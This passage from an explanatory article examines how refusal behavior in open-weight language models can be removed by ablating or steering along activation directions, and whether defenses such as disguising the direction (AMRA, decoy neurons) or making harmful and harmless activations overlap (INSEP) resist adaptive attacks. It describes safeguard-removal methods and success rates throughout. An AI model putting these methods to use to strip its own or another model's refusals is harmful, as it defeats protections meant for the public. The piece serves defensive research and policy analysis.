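The GPT-OSS-20B result is the most striking because ablation removed nearly all the model's refusals, even though OpenAI had trained it to reason about its safety policies before answering.

But counting refusals overstates how well the attack worked. Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse and scored the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help). Average scores after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, and most were between 0.5 and 0.7. Ablating the prompt direction produced higher scores than ablating the reasoning direction on three of the models, but on the DeepSeek model based on Llama it averaged 0.29, compared with 0.89 for the reasoning direction.

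The attack also did more damage to the models' abilities. On difficult tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, ablating the reasoning direction typically lowered scores by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that had scored 50% would drop to between 35% and 47.5%. With the prompt direction ablated, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its chains of thought on the 24 prompts, up from 2.4%, and it sometimes got stuck in loops or wrote gibberish.

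These losses are much larger than those in the 2024 experiments, but the tests were also harder, so the comparison is not exact. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate cleanly from general ability in reasoning models. This gives some protection, because an attacker usually wants a model that is both capable and compliant. That protection comes from how the model works, and keeping the direction secret adds nothing to it. The experiments did not include the strongest closed models, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to them.

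### Several directions, one control

In most layers, the prompt and reasoning directions had fairly low cosine similarity, even though ablating either one reduced refusals. This fits other evidence that models have more than one refusal direction.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization, instead of averaging activations, to search for a vector that causes refusal when added, stops refusal when ablated, and changes harmless answers as little as possible. On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the resulting directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and subtracting them worked better on average. The optimized directions also had milder side effects. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8% on TruthfulQA before intervention, 63.3% after ablation of the difference-in-means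 direction, and 67.9% after ablation of the optimized one. Even perfect secrecy about the difference-in-means vector would therefore not protect the direction most useful to an attacker.

They then searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of all the vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the λ's are numbers that are zero or greater, with at least one above zero. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions. Two edges of a cone, such as b₁ and b₂, have a cosine similarity of 0, yet both control refusal. A direction exactly in the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a similarity of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each edge. An attacker's direction can therefore look quite different from the operator's and still work.

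Removing one direction at an early layer can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears later, so perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that stay unaffected by interventions on the others, and found several.

Joad and colleagues reached a compatible result with the 11 kinds of refusal described in the first section. Steering strongly along any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, in most cases to more than 90%. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally matching one recognizable concept. The kinds of refusal shared a small core of features but also had features of their own, which affected the style of the refusal. For example, steering along the direction for requests that treat the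 model as human made the model stress that it is not human.

But the choice of direction mattered more for ablation than for steering. Joad and colleagues ablated each of the 11 directions in turn and counted how many refused prompts the model then answered. On Gemma 2 9B, no single direction reversed more than about 14% of refusals, while a direction they computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%. The mixed direction also did best on their Llama and Qwen models, at 70% and 87%, though one individual direction reached 74% on Qwen.

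The mix of prompts probably explains part of the gap between these low figures and the success of a single direction in 2024, since many of these refusals had nothing to do with safety. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety-related prompts, while models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of other prompts, such as vague or impossible requests. So an attacker can't expect broad success from ablating just any refusal-related direction. The attacker can address this by estimating a direction from a wider variety of prompts, which doesn't require the operator's secret.

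There is also some redundancy across layers, which suggests that an attacker doesn't have to find one special layer. In an informal replication on Llama 3.1 8B, ablating each layer's own direction got the model to comply with 97% of harmful requests. Skipping the layer whose direction had seemed most important gave 98%, and ablating that layer's direction at every layer gave 97%. This was one small model, and the test for refusal was crude phrase matching.

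Redundancy can also hinder an attacker. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features that stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier refusal features. Such backups could restore refusal after an attacker removes one part of the mechanism. But in the experiments above, removing a well-chosen direction was usually enough to suppress refusal.

### Steering along random directions

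An attacker may not need a refusal direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models along random directions. They tried 1,000 directions on each of 100 harmful requests that the models always refused without steering. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 4.6% of trials and Qwen 2.5 7B in 3.8%. Nonsensical answers didn't count as harmful, and the steering strength used for Llama lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by less than 1%.

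These rates are far lower than those for ablating a good refusal direction, which worked on most requests in most models, so knowing the direction is still a large advantage. These rates also varied by topic. On Llama, the rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content and economic harm.

But someone with a private copy of the model can keep trying random directions. If each had an independent 4.6% chance of working on a request, 15 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, it would take about 700 attempts, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. The attacker would still need some way to recognize a useful answer.

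Random steering can have an effect because it adds a large vector, a sizable fraction of the length of a normal activation, not because it happens to find the refusal direction. As the previous section showed, a random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions is almost unrelated to any particular one. Even if refusal occupied a five-dimensional cone, a random direction's typical overlap with the space containing that cone would be about √(5/4096), or 0.035. Ablating a random direction would do almost nothing, since on average it would remove about 0.02% of a vector lying along the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues think the large vector added by steering disrupts the processing that produces refusal in the early and middle layers. This fits the finding that random steering on Llama worked best in the middle layers and much less well in late ones.

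Steering along 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, including harmless concepts such as "providing a list of options", had an overall success rate of 4.6%, the same as steering along random directions. Of these features, 817 worked on at least one request, but even the most effective worked on only 35 of the 100 requests. The harmful features had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction.

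Overlap does seem to matter for some other steering vectors. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models and found that a vector's effect on safety correlated with its overlap with the refusal direction. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports weaker refusal from vectors meant for ordinary purposes, such as formatting answers as JSON. These results need not conflict with those of Korznikov and colleagues, because a vector estimated from ordinary behavior may share something with refusal, while a random one can do damage without any overlap.

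An attacker can also combine random directions into a much stronger one. Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had each worked on the same harmful request, and the averaged vector worked on many requests they had not used to choose the vectors. An earlier version of the paper reports that this increased harmful compliance fourfold on average over random steering. On Falcon3 7B the rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, but on one larger Qwen model the method had the opposite effect. The attacker only needs to steer the model and see its outputs, without measuring activations or knowing the operator's secret.

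### The access these attacks require

All of these attacks require being able to change a model's activations or weights. The researchers could do this because they worked mainly on open models, with white-box access. Someone who can only type prompts can't carry out these attacks. Whether knowing the direction could help that person in some other way is a separate question.

Korznikov and colleagues got part of this power without the weights by using a commercial service that lets customers steer Llama 3.1 8B along named features. With the service's default settings, turning up the "brand identity" feature made the model answer two harmful requests it would normally refuse. The first section described customers who could steer a model but would not know which direction to use. These experiments suggest that they could find a useful one by trial and error, so an operator who offers steering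 can't rely on keeping the refusal direction secret.

Knowing the direction makes an existing attack cheaper for people who do have the weights. As Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, these people could already remove refusal by further training the model on harmful examples. Using the direction to edit the weights requires no training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

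## Can a direction stay secret once the weights are public?

The researchers in the previous section downloaded each model and measured its refusal direction themselves. Anyone else with the weights can do the same for any direction that training has left in a model.

### What publishing the weights gives away

Write h(x; W) for the activation that a model with weights W computes for a prompt x, at some chosen layer and token. With n harmful prompts x₁, …, xₙ and n harmless prompts y₁, …, yₙ, the difference in means is

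r = (1/n)[h(x₁; W) + … + h(xₙ; W)] − (1/n)[h(y₁; W) + … + h(yₙ; W)]

To keep r secret, a developer would have to withhold something on the right-hand side. W is public, and h is the model, which computes these activations every time it answers a question. That leaves the prompts, the layer and the token. Anyone can write requests that the model will probably refuse and check them by running the model on them. There are few plausible layers and tokens, so an attacker can try each candidate direction and see whether the model still refuses.

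The developer can't avoid this by deleting its estimate of r or by never computing one. Unlike an encryption key, which is lost once every copy is deleted, r can be computed from the weights for as long as someone has them.

This argument assumes that r doesn't depend heavily on the exact prompts used to find it, and that needs evidence. An outsider's prompts will differ from the developer's, so if r did depend heavily on them, the developer could protect it by keeping the prompts secret. The argument also assumes that the usual recipe recovers the true direction, which some defenses try to prevent by disguising it.

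### How much does the choice of prompts matter?

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnchorRep* while developing a defense against jailbreaks that transfer between models. Their method uses the refusal direction as a training target, so they needed to know how reliable their estimate of that direction was.

They computed the direction a little differently from the formula above. They took 15 harmful prompts and compared the activations for each prompt alone with those for the same prompt followed by a refusal, which they worded in ten ways. Both sides of this contrast contain the same harmful requests, so it should pick out refusal more cleanly than a comparison of harmful with harmless prompts. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time on Llama 3 8B:

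| Change to the recipe | Cosine similarity with the original estimate |
|---|---|
| None, but with new random seeds | 0.98–0.99 |
| 5 prompts | 0.98 |
| 30 prompts | 0.99 |
| 3 refusal wordings | 0.96 |
| 20 refusal wordings | 0.98 |
| 10 refusals phrased differently | 0.94 |

Reruns of the unchanged recipe had an average similarity of 0.995. The lowest similarity between any two estimates was 0.85, when both the number of refusals and their phrasing differed. By the calculation in the first section, ablating an estimate whose cosine with the original direction is 0.94 removes 88% of a vector along that direction, and ablating one with a cosine of 0.85 removes 72%.

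Wertheizer and colleagues also trained a second defended model using the direction from the differently phrased refusals. None of the transferred attacks worked on it, the same result as with the original direction. This shows that the less similar estimate could replace the original in training, though it doesn't test ablation.

These measurements come from one model, but studies of other models that use the ordinary contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mostly agree. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, estimated the refusal direction of Llama 3.1 8B from five sets of only 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts each, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.939 between the estimates. The kind of refusal that the prompts provoke matters more than which prompts are used. Joad and colleagues found similarities of typically only 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds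 of refusal (see the first section), so an attacker needs prompts that provoke the right kind of refusal, but not the developer's particular list.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* redrew its prompts at random 64 times from a pool of 256 and found similarities above 0.9 in nearly every case. The exception was the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B after safety training, where similarities fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. The paper also found that interventions in this model's early layers had unstable effects. In such a case, an attacker could use a later layer or more prompts.

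In *RAS*, Huang and colleagues also measured refusal directions on the official releases of three models, then used them to score 18 modified versions that other people had made. The scores correlated at 0.93 with how well each version resisted harmful requests. So a direction measured on a public model can still be informative about models derived from it, and an operator who fine-tunes a public model in private can't assume that the new model's refusal direction is secret.

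### Guessing and measuring in 4,096 dimensions

The second section gave 0.016 as the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and the refusal direction. To see where that number comes from, rotate the space, which changes no angles, until the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). Its cosine similarity with a random direction u of length 1 is then just the first entry of u. The squares of the 4,096 entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square is 1/4096 on average. The first entry therefore has a typical size of

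√(1/4096) = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

Measurements on real models fit this. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared random vectors with the refusal direction and two other meaningful directions in one Llama and one Qwen model, and every cosine was below 0.05.

The chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.85 with the refusal direction is less than one in 10¹¹⁰⁰. The two least similar estimates in *AnchorRep* matched each other that closely, and five prompts were enough to produce an estimate with a cosine of 0.98 to the original.

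Measuring is so much easier because each prompt gives information about all 4,096 numbers at once. A simple model shows how quickly the estimate improves. Suppose each activation is the true average for its group (harmful or harmless) plus an error that depends on the particular prompt. Let D be the distance between the two true averages, and s the typical length of one error. If the errors are independent, averaging n prompts reduces the squared length of the error to s²/n, and subtracting one average from the other gives a total of 2s²/n. In a large space, a random error is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, for the same reason that random guesses fail. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

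cosine with the true direction ≈ D / √(D² + 2s²/n)

If s equals D, so that prompts within a group vary about as much as the groups differ, five prompts of each kind give a cosine of 0.85, 15 give 0.94 and 128 give 0.99. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so adding dimensions makes the task harder only if it lengthens the errors relative to the difference between the groups.

Averaging over prompts can't remove an error that they all share. Rewording every refusal may shift every activation in a similar way, which probably explains why new phrasing changed the direction in *AnchorRep* more than new random seeds did.

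How well a direction is protected therefore depends on how many candidates remain once the attacker has seen everything public, and very little on the total number of possible directions. The illustrative count in the second section left 1,600 candidates, or about 11 bits of uncertainty, while a modern encryption key has at least 128 bits. Doubling the length of the activations would make blind guessing far harder still, but the attacker would have the same 1,600 candidates to try.

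### Are newer open models harder to edit?

A stable estimate of the direction helps an attacker only if removing the direction works. The developer of one editing method has claimed that direction-based abliteration increasingly fails on new models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of open models, each an older and a newer release from the same family.

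Young edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with one method that never estimates a direction. The last optimizes the weights so that the model processes harmful prompts more like harmless ones. All the edits had the same search budget and the same limit on how far they could change the model's answers to harmless prompts. Young gave each model 972 harmful prompts, and an automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the older and then the newer model of each pair refused. The third column shows the results for the direction-based edit that left each model with the fewest refusals.

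| Pair (older → newer) | Before editing | Best direction-based edit | Edit without a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 3.6 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 3.7 → 4.0 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
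| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 12.2 → 18.0 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

Newer models were not consistently more resistant to direction-based edits. The newer OLMo model was much more resistant than the older one, but the newer Mistral model was about as easy to edit as its predecessor. One direction-based edit failed completely on the newer Gemma model, which refused 90.1% of the prompts afterward.

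When Young repeated the experiment on the smallest pair with new random seeds, refusal rates typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and one changed by 25. Young ran each method only once on the larger models. The direction-based result for OLMo was the only change between generations that clearly exceeded this run-to-run variation.

The OLMo result is the best evidence here that an open model can resist an attacker who has measured its direction. Young didn't establish the reason. The newer model's refusals may be more varied, or its later layers may compensate for the edit. Another possible reason is that both OLMo models and both Gemma models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets part of an ablated direction back in. A version of one edit that accounted for this rescaling lowered refusals on all four models by 3 to 20 points, but it also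 lowered the newer Gemma model's average performance on capability tests by 21 points. None of these explanations depends on the attacker not knowing the direction.

The resistance was also limited. After its most effective edit, each of the newer models refused between 0.6% and 18% of the harmful prompts. Young's search budget was modest, and some modified models that other people had already published refused even fewer prompts. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. These public versions' average scores on capability tests stayed within one point of the originals'.

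As in the earlier experiments, an answer that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. A second classifier labeled about 75% of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful.

### Removing refusal without finding a direction

In four of the ten models Young tested, the edit that doesn't estimate a direction left fewer refusals than any of the direction-based edits. Even if a developer could keep a direction from being measured, others could still use this edit to reduce refusals.

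Fine-tuning on harmful examples is an older way to remove refusal. Training adjusts the weights according to the model's outputs, so an attacker doesn't need to know which direction carried refusal, or whether a single direction did. Yan's digit network in the second section had the same weakness, since a little extra training made it work without its key. Young describes fine-tuning as a cheap way to remove safety training.

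Huang and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2024) showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents might therefore, without noticing, make the model less likely to refuse.

Other people start from a model that never learned to refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, describes training sets that deliberately leave out examples of safe behavior. One model trained on such data was built on Mistral 7B, whose original version had no moderation, so the new model has no refusal behavior that keeping a direction secret could protect.

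An attacker often doesn't need to edit the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but that asking again a few times got past the refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on.

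The developer of an open model also gives up most of the alternatives to refusal. AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and banning users all require control over access to the model. It says refusal training still works on open models but is "often easily reversible with access to the weights". Open models are also fairly close in ability to the best closed ones. On AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

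### Does secrecy still stop unskilled users?

The best argument for secrecy is that most people who might misuse a model don't know how to measure a direction. If the developer doesn't publish it, they would have to learn, and many might give up. Secrecy would then be worthwhile even though experts could still find the direction.

Keeping a direction secret was more plausible a few years ago. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a public-radio story from May 2026, says that removing an open model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. Young notes that anyone can now get software that automates the whole process. The software estimates the direction itself, so its users don't need the developer's vector.

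Many people don't need the software, because they can download a model that someone else has edited. WNYC counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

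These are counts of uploads, and they probably include many repackaged copies of the same model. The tags are also only uploaders' claims, though they seem broadly accurate, at least for well-known models. The eight public releases that Young tested refused an average of 6% of the harmful prompts, while the study's ten original models refused 80%.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a better case for keeping some obstacles. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making models without safeguards freely available to everyone. Having to do the work would plausibly deter some people. However, this is an argument for restricting the distribution of edited models, which keeping the direction secret doesn't do.

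Restricting distribution is difficult too. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for offensive hacking. In November, another edited version by the same creator was still on the site, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Removing a page also doesn't delete copies people have already saved.

Withholding the developer's estimate of the direction might delay the first edit of a newly released model, but very slightly. The first person to edit it will probably be skilled and able to measure the direction from a few dozen prompts, and everyone else can wait for the edited copy.

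## Can the direction be hidden inside published weights?

The refusal directions in the previous section were easy to measure because nobody had tried to prevent it. A developer could alter a model before publishing it so that the usual difference in means gives a direction that is harmless to remove. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2026. Others have trained models to keep refusing after an attacker removes the refusal direction.

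Disguising the direction is a different kind of protection from making refusal survive its ablation. A disguised direction must still be kept secret, because an attacker who learns it some other way may be able to use it. If refusal survives ablation, the developer loses very little when the direction leaks.

### Moving the refusal signal

The simplest disguise moves the refusal signal to a different direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes a method of this kind called AMRA. It edits the matrices that write to the residual stream. Where an original matrix would write along the refusal direction r̂, the edited one writes along a random vector q, called an alias. For a single direction, an output y becomes

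y′ = y − (r̂·y)r̂ + (r̂·y)q

Later layers would not process the new signal correctly, so AMRA also adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that their outputs match the original model's as closely as possible.

In the three-number example from the first section, r̂ is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the harmful and harmless averages are (3, 2, 2) and (1, 0, 1). Suppose the alias is q = (2/3, −1/3, −2/3), which is perpendicular to r̂. Moving the signal from r̂ to q changes the averages to (3, −2, −2) and (1, −1, 0). Neither has any component along r̂, so ablating r̂ would now do nothing. But an attacker who subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one in the edited model gets (2, −1, −2), which is 3q, and so finds the alias. Since later layers now read refusal from q, ablating it should stop refusal as before.

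As the second section explained, shuffling the channels failed to hide a direction for the same reason. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) found in *Decoy Direction Optimization* that other linear disguises also fail when the attacker measures the direction again on the disguised model. On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time with no defense, 68% with the refusal signal rotated by 60 degrees, and 86% and 92% with two other linear disguises.

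AMRA is messier than the three-number example because it edits only some layers and corrects the later ones only approximately. That could make the alias harder to measure, and the results show some benefit. Truong used a refusal score on which higher numbers mean stronger refusal. After abliteration, Llama 3 8B scored 5.69 without AMRA and 7.85 with it, a gain of 2.16 points on that scale. Gemma 2 9B scored −16.01 without it and −1.31 with it, a gain of 14.70 points.

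Neither result shows that AMRA stops a successful attack. Without AMRA, the Llama model's score fell from 10.03 after abliteration but stayed positive, so the attack had only partly suppressed refusal. AMRA raised Gemma's score much more, but the score was still negative, and Truong concludes that the attack still partly works. AMRA barely affected Llama's other abilities, but Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong tested only one kind of abliteration.

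### Adding a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization, or DDO, leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a larger signal next to it. The MLP part of each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons, each of which reads the activation and writes some multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. DDO takes over neurons that contribute little. Each of these now measures the refusal component z = r̂·x of its input x and writes

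s·g(z)·u

where u is a decoy direction perpendicular to r̂, and s sets the strength. The function g(z) is small when z is negative and grows roughly with z² when z is large and positive. A harmful prompt therefore gets a much larger decoy than a harmless one.

In the three-number example, the harmful activations have components of 6 and 2 along r̂, and the harmless ones both have 1. If the decoy's size were exactly z², the harmful activations would get decoys of 36 and 4, which average 20, and the harmless ones would get decoys of 1. The difference in means would then be 3 along r̂ and 19 along u. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is

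3 / √(3² + 19²) ≈ 0.16

If a later layer writes more refusal signal along r̂, ablating this estimate removes only 0.16², or about 2.4%, of what that layer adds.

A small overlap doesn't guarantee protection, though. Ablation acts on the whole activation, so it subtracts enough of the estimate to cancel the decoy, which can also remove most of the existing refusal signal. An activation with 6 units along r̂ and 36 along u would keep only about 0.3 units along r̂. This may help explain why random decoys lowered attack success on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3% in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments.

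DDO therefore tunes the decoys against a simulated attack. It estimates the direction on the defended model, ablates it, and adjusts the decoys so that ablation changes the model's output as little as possible. It also trains the decoys to leave refusals and ordinary answers intact. Attack success fell to 1.8% with this tuning, compared with 43.2% when the simulated attack was left out.

Using more prompts doesn't help the attacker much. The decoy is an error that harmful prompts share, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove it. Attack success stayed between 6% and 12% as Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of prompts available to the attacker from 32 to 1,024 of each kind.

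DDO also kept the standard attack's success rate below 10% on all six model families in the main comparison. Each run takes about two minutes on a single processor, and the finished model is no slower than the original. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and a conversation score fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10.

### What happens when the attacker measures again?

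After removing the decoy, an attacker can measure again and detect what remains. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack of up to eight rounds. In each round, the attacker estimates a new direction while the earlier ones are still ablated. The attacker can stop after whichever round works best.

Protecting against several directions requires several decoys that respond differently to different prompts. Large decoys disrupt the model, so their total strength is limited, and using more of them makes each one weaker. If the squares of their strengths can add up to at most B², then k equal decoys can each have a strength of at most B/√k, so four decoys could each be only half as strong as a single decoy.

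The results on Llama 3 8B were:

| Defense | Success of the standard attack | Highest success over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% |
| DDO, one decoy per layer | 1.8% | not reported |
| DDO, eight kinds of decoy | 0.1% | 65% |
| DDO, eight kinds, tuned separately | 0.6% | 75% |

Circuit Breakers, ReFAT and RepBend are earlier defenses that retrain the model. The 1.8% and 65% figures come from different versions of DDO. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, since three automatic judges scored the standard attack and only one scored the adaptive attack.

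In the last column, DDO's 65% is only slightly better than having no defense, and the separately tuned version did no better than having none. The trained defenses also did far worse than against the standard attack. Even the best of them, RepBend, let 58% of attempts succeed.

DDO did make the attack more damaging to the model, which would matter to an attacker who wants a capable one. By the round with 65% success, the defended model's conversation score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17. On the undefended model, the attack succeeded 73% of the time in the first round, and the score fell only from 7.89 to 7.47.

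Removing many directions at once also worked against the version with one decoy per layer. The attack's success rate rose from 4% with one direction removed to 39% with 16 and 79% with 32, close to the undefended model's 80%. A separate experiment on a similar version found only 5% success with 16 directions removed, so it's unclear how many an attacker would usually need to remove. The attack doesn't require knowing which direction the developer was protecting.

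DDO held up better against attempts to find and disable the edited neurons. Those attempts raised attack success to 17% at most. But the edited neurons have unusual weights that a detector could flag. Muhamed and colleagues describe a way to disguise those weights but didn't use it in their tests.

### The original weights as a key

In these tests, the attacker knows that the developer used DDO and can study the published weights, so the method follows Kerckhoffs's principle. But Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the model from before DDO and won't fine-tune the published one.

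The original weights are effectively the secret key. Someone who has them can abliterate the original model, which has the same abilities and no decoys. They could probably also measure the true refusal direction in the original model and ablate it in the defended one, since DDO leaves that direction in place. A leaked copy of the developer's estimate of the direction might be just as useful. Muhamed and colleagues tested neither of these attacks.

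The assumption holds only if the developer applies DDO before the first release and keeps the original private from then on. Truong states that AMRA has the same requirement, and that access to the original model "defeats the purpose". The assumption fails for any model that is already public, including Llama 3 8B and the others in these experiments. The researchers could use these models to measure how well the defenses resist attack, but defending them now would not stop anyone who can find an original copy.

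Muhamed and colleagues suggest that a site hosting models could apply DDO before distributing them. This might deter people who take whatever version the site offers, but it would do little against anyone willing to look for the original elsewhere.

The original is also a hard key to replace, because a leaked original would be just as useful against a new disguise of the same model. An undefended sibling of the model might also reveal roughly where the defended model's direction is, since the previous section described directions measured on official models that were informative about modified versions of them.

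A developer can't control whether an attacker fine-tunes the model. The assumption that attackers won't fine-tune describes people who only run ready-made abliteration software. Muhamed and colleagues say DDO is meant to stop these attackers.

### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier defenses don't address what makes abliteration possible. Harmful and harmless prompts still produce clearly different activations, so an attacker can estimate another usable direction from different prompts, another layer or another token. DDO's results against the adaptive attack support this criticism.

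INSEP instead trains the model so that the two groups of activations overlap along the difference in means. For each prompt, compute p = h·r̂, the component of its activation along that direction. Let m₁ and v₁ be the mean and variance of p over harmful prompts, and m₀ and v₀ the same for harmless ones. The separability ratio is

d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

The ratio is large when the averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group. In the three-number example, the harmful components of 6 and 2 have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, and the harmless components of 1 and 1 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0. The ratio is therefore (4 − 1)²/4 = 2.25.

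Suppose training changes the harmful components to 3 and 1, and the harmless ones to 2.5 and 0.5. The means are now 2 and 1.5, and both variances are 1, so the ratio is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. A prompt's component along r̂ is now a weak indicator of whether the prompt is harmful. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't have the same effect, because halving every component would leave the ratio at 2.25.

At each training step, INSEP selects the prompts that are easiest to tell apart, recomputes r̂ from them, and adjusts a small set of added weights to lower the ratio. At the same time, it trains the model to reproduce the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. It also trains the model to refuse when the answer has already begun with words of agreement.

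In a middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the average gap between the groups from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the standard deviation within them from 0.39 to 1.33. By the formula above, the ratio fell from about 15 to about 0.002.

A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must still distinguish them somehow. Even after INSEP training, Brugere and colleagues found another direction along which a harmful prompt had a larger component than a harmless one 99.9% of the time. But ablating that direction had almost no effect. Afterward, an automatic classifier scored harm at 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.395 for the same attack on the undefended model.

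Some other direction may still control refusal. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches the defended model for a direction by its effect on behavior, the method Wollschläger and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier. If such a search succeeded, it would show that INSEP, too, only hides the direction that controls refusal.

There is already some evidence that the choice of token matters. The standard version of INSEP protects only the last token of the prompt. When attackers could also take measurements at the four tokens before it, the worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B was 0.328. Training on all five tokens lowered this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. Both scores are well below the undefended model's 0.795.

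### How INSEP compares with other defenses

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defenses, including INSEP, against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights. The fifth, prefilling, writes the opening words of the model's answer so that the model seems to have already agreed.

A defense can lower harm by making the model useless, so they also measured how well the model worked. For each defense, they calculated

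composite = (1 − harm) × usability × retained knowledge

Usability is the lowest of three rates: how often answers are coherent, how often they address the question, and how often the model doesn't refuse harmless requests. Retained knowledge is the model's accuracy on a broad test divided by the original model's, capped at 1. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, INSEP had an average harm of 0.075, a usability of 0.936, and no loss on the knowledge test, so its composite was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87.

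The averages across models were:

| Defense | Harm, averaged over attacks | Composite | Composite under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

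INSEP had the highest average composite score on all eight models. Under the worst attack, it led on seven. Circuit Breakers did slightly better on Mistral 7B, but more than a third of its answers there were incoherent or evasive. INSEP's main drawback was refusing more harmless requests on some models, up to about 22% on Phi-4.

Harm alone is a misleading measure, as AMRA's results show. AMRA had the second-lowest average harm, but its composite score was below the undefended model's because it often damaged the model. With AMRA, only 17% of Gemma 2 2B's answers addressed the question. These results used each method's default settings. Tuning AMRA for Qwen2.5 7B raised its composite score on that model from 0.416 to 0.743, still below the 0.864 that INSEP scored without tuning.

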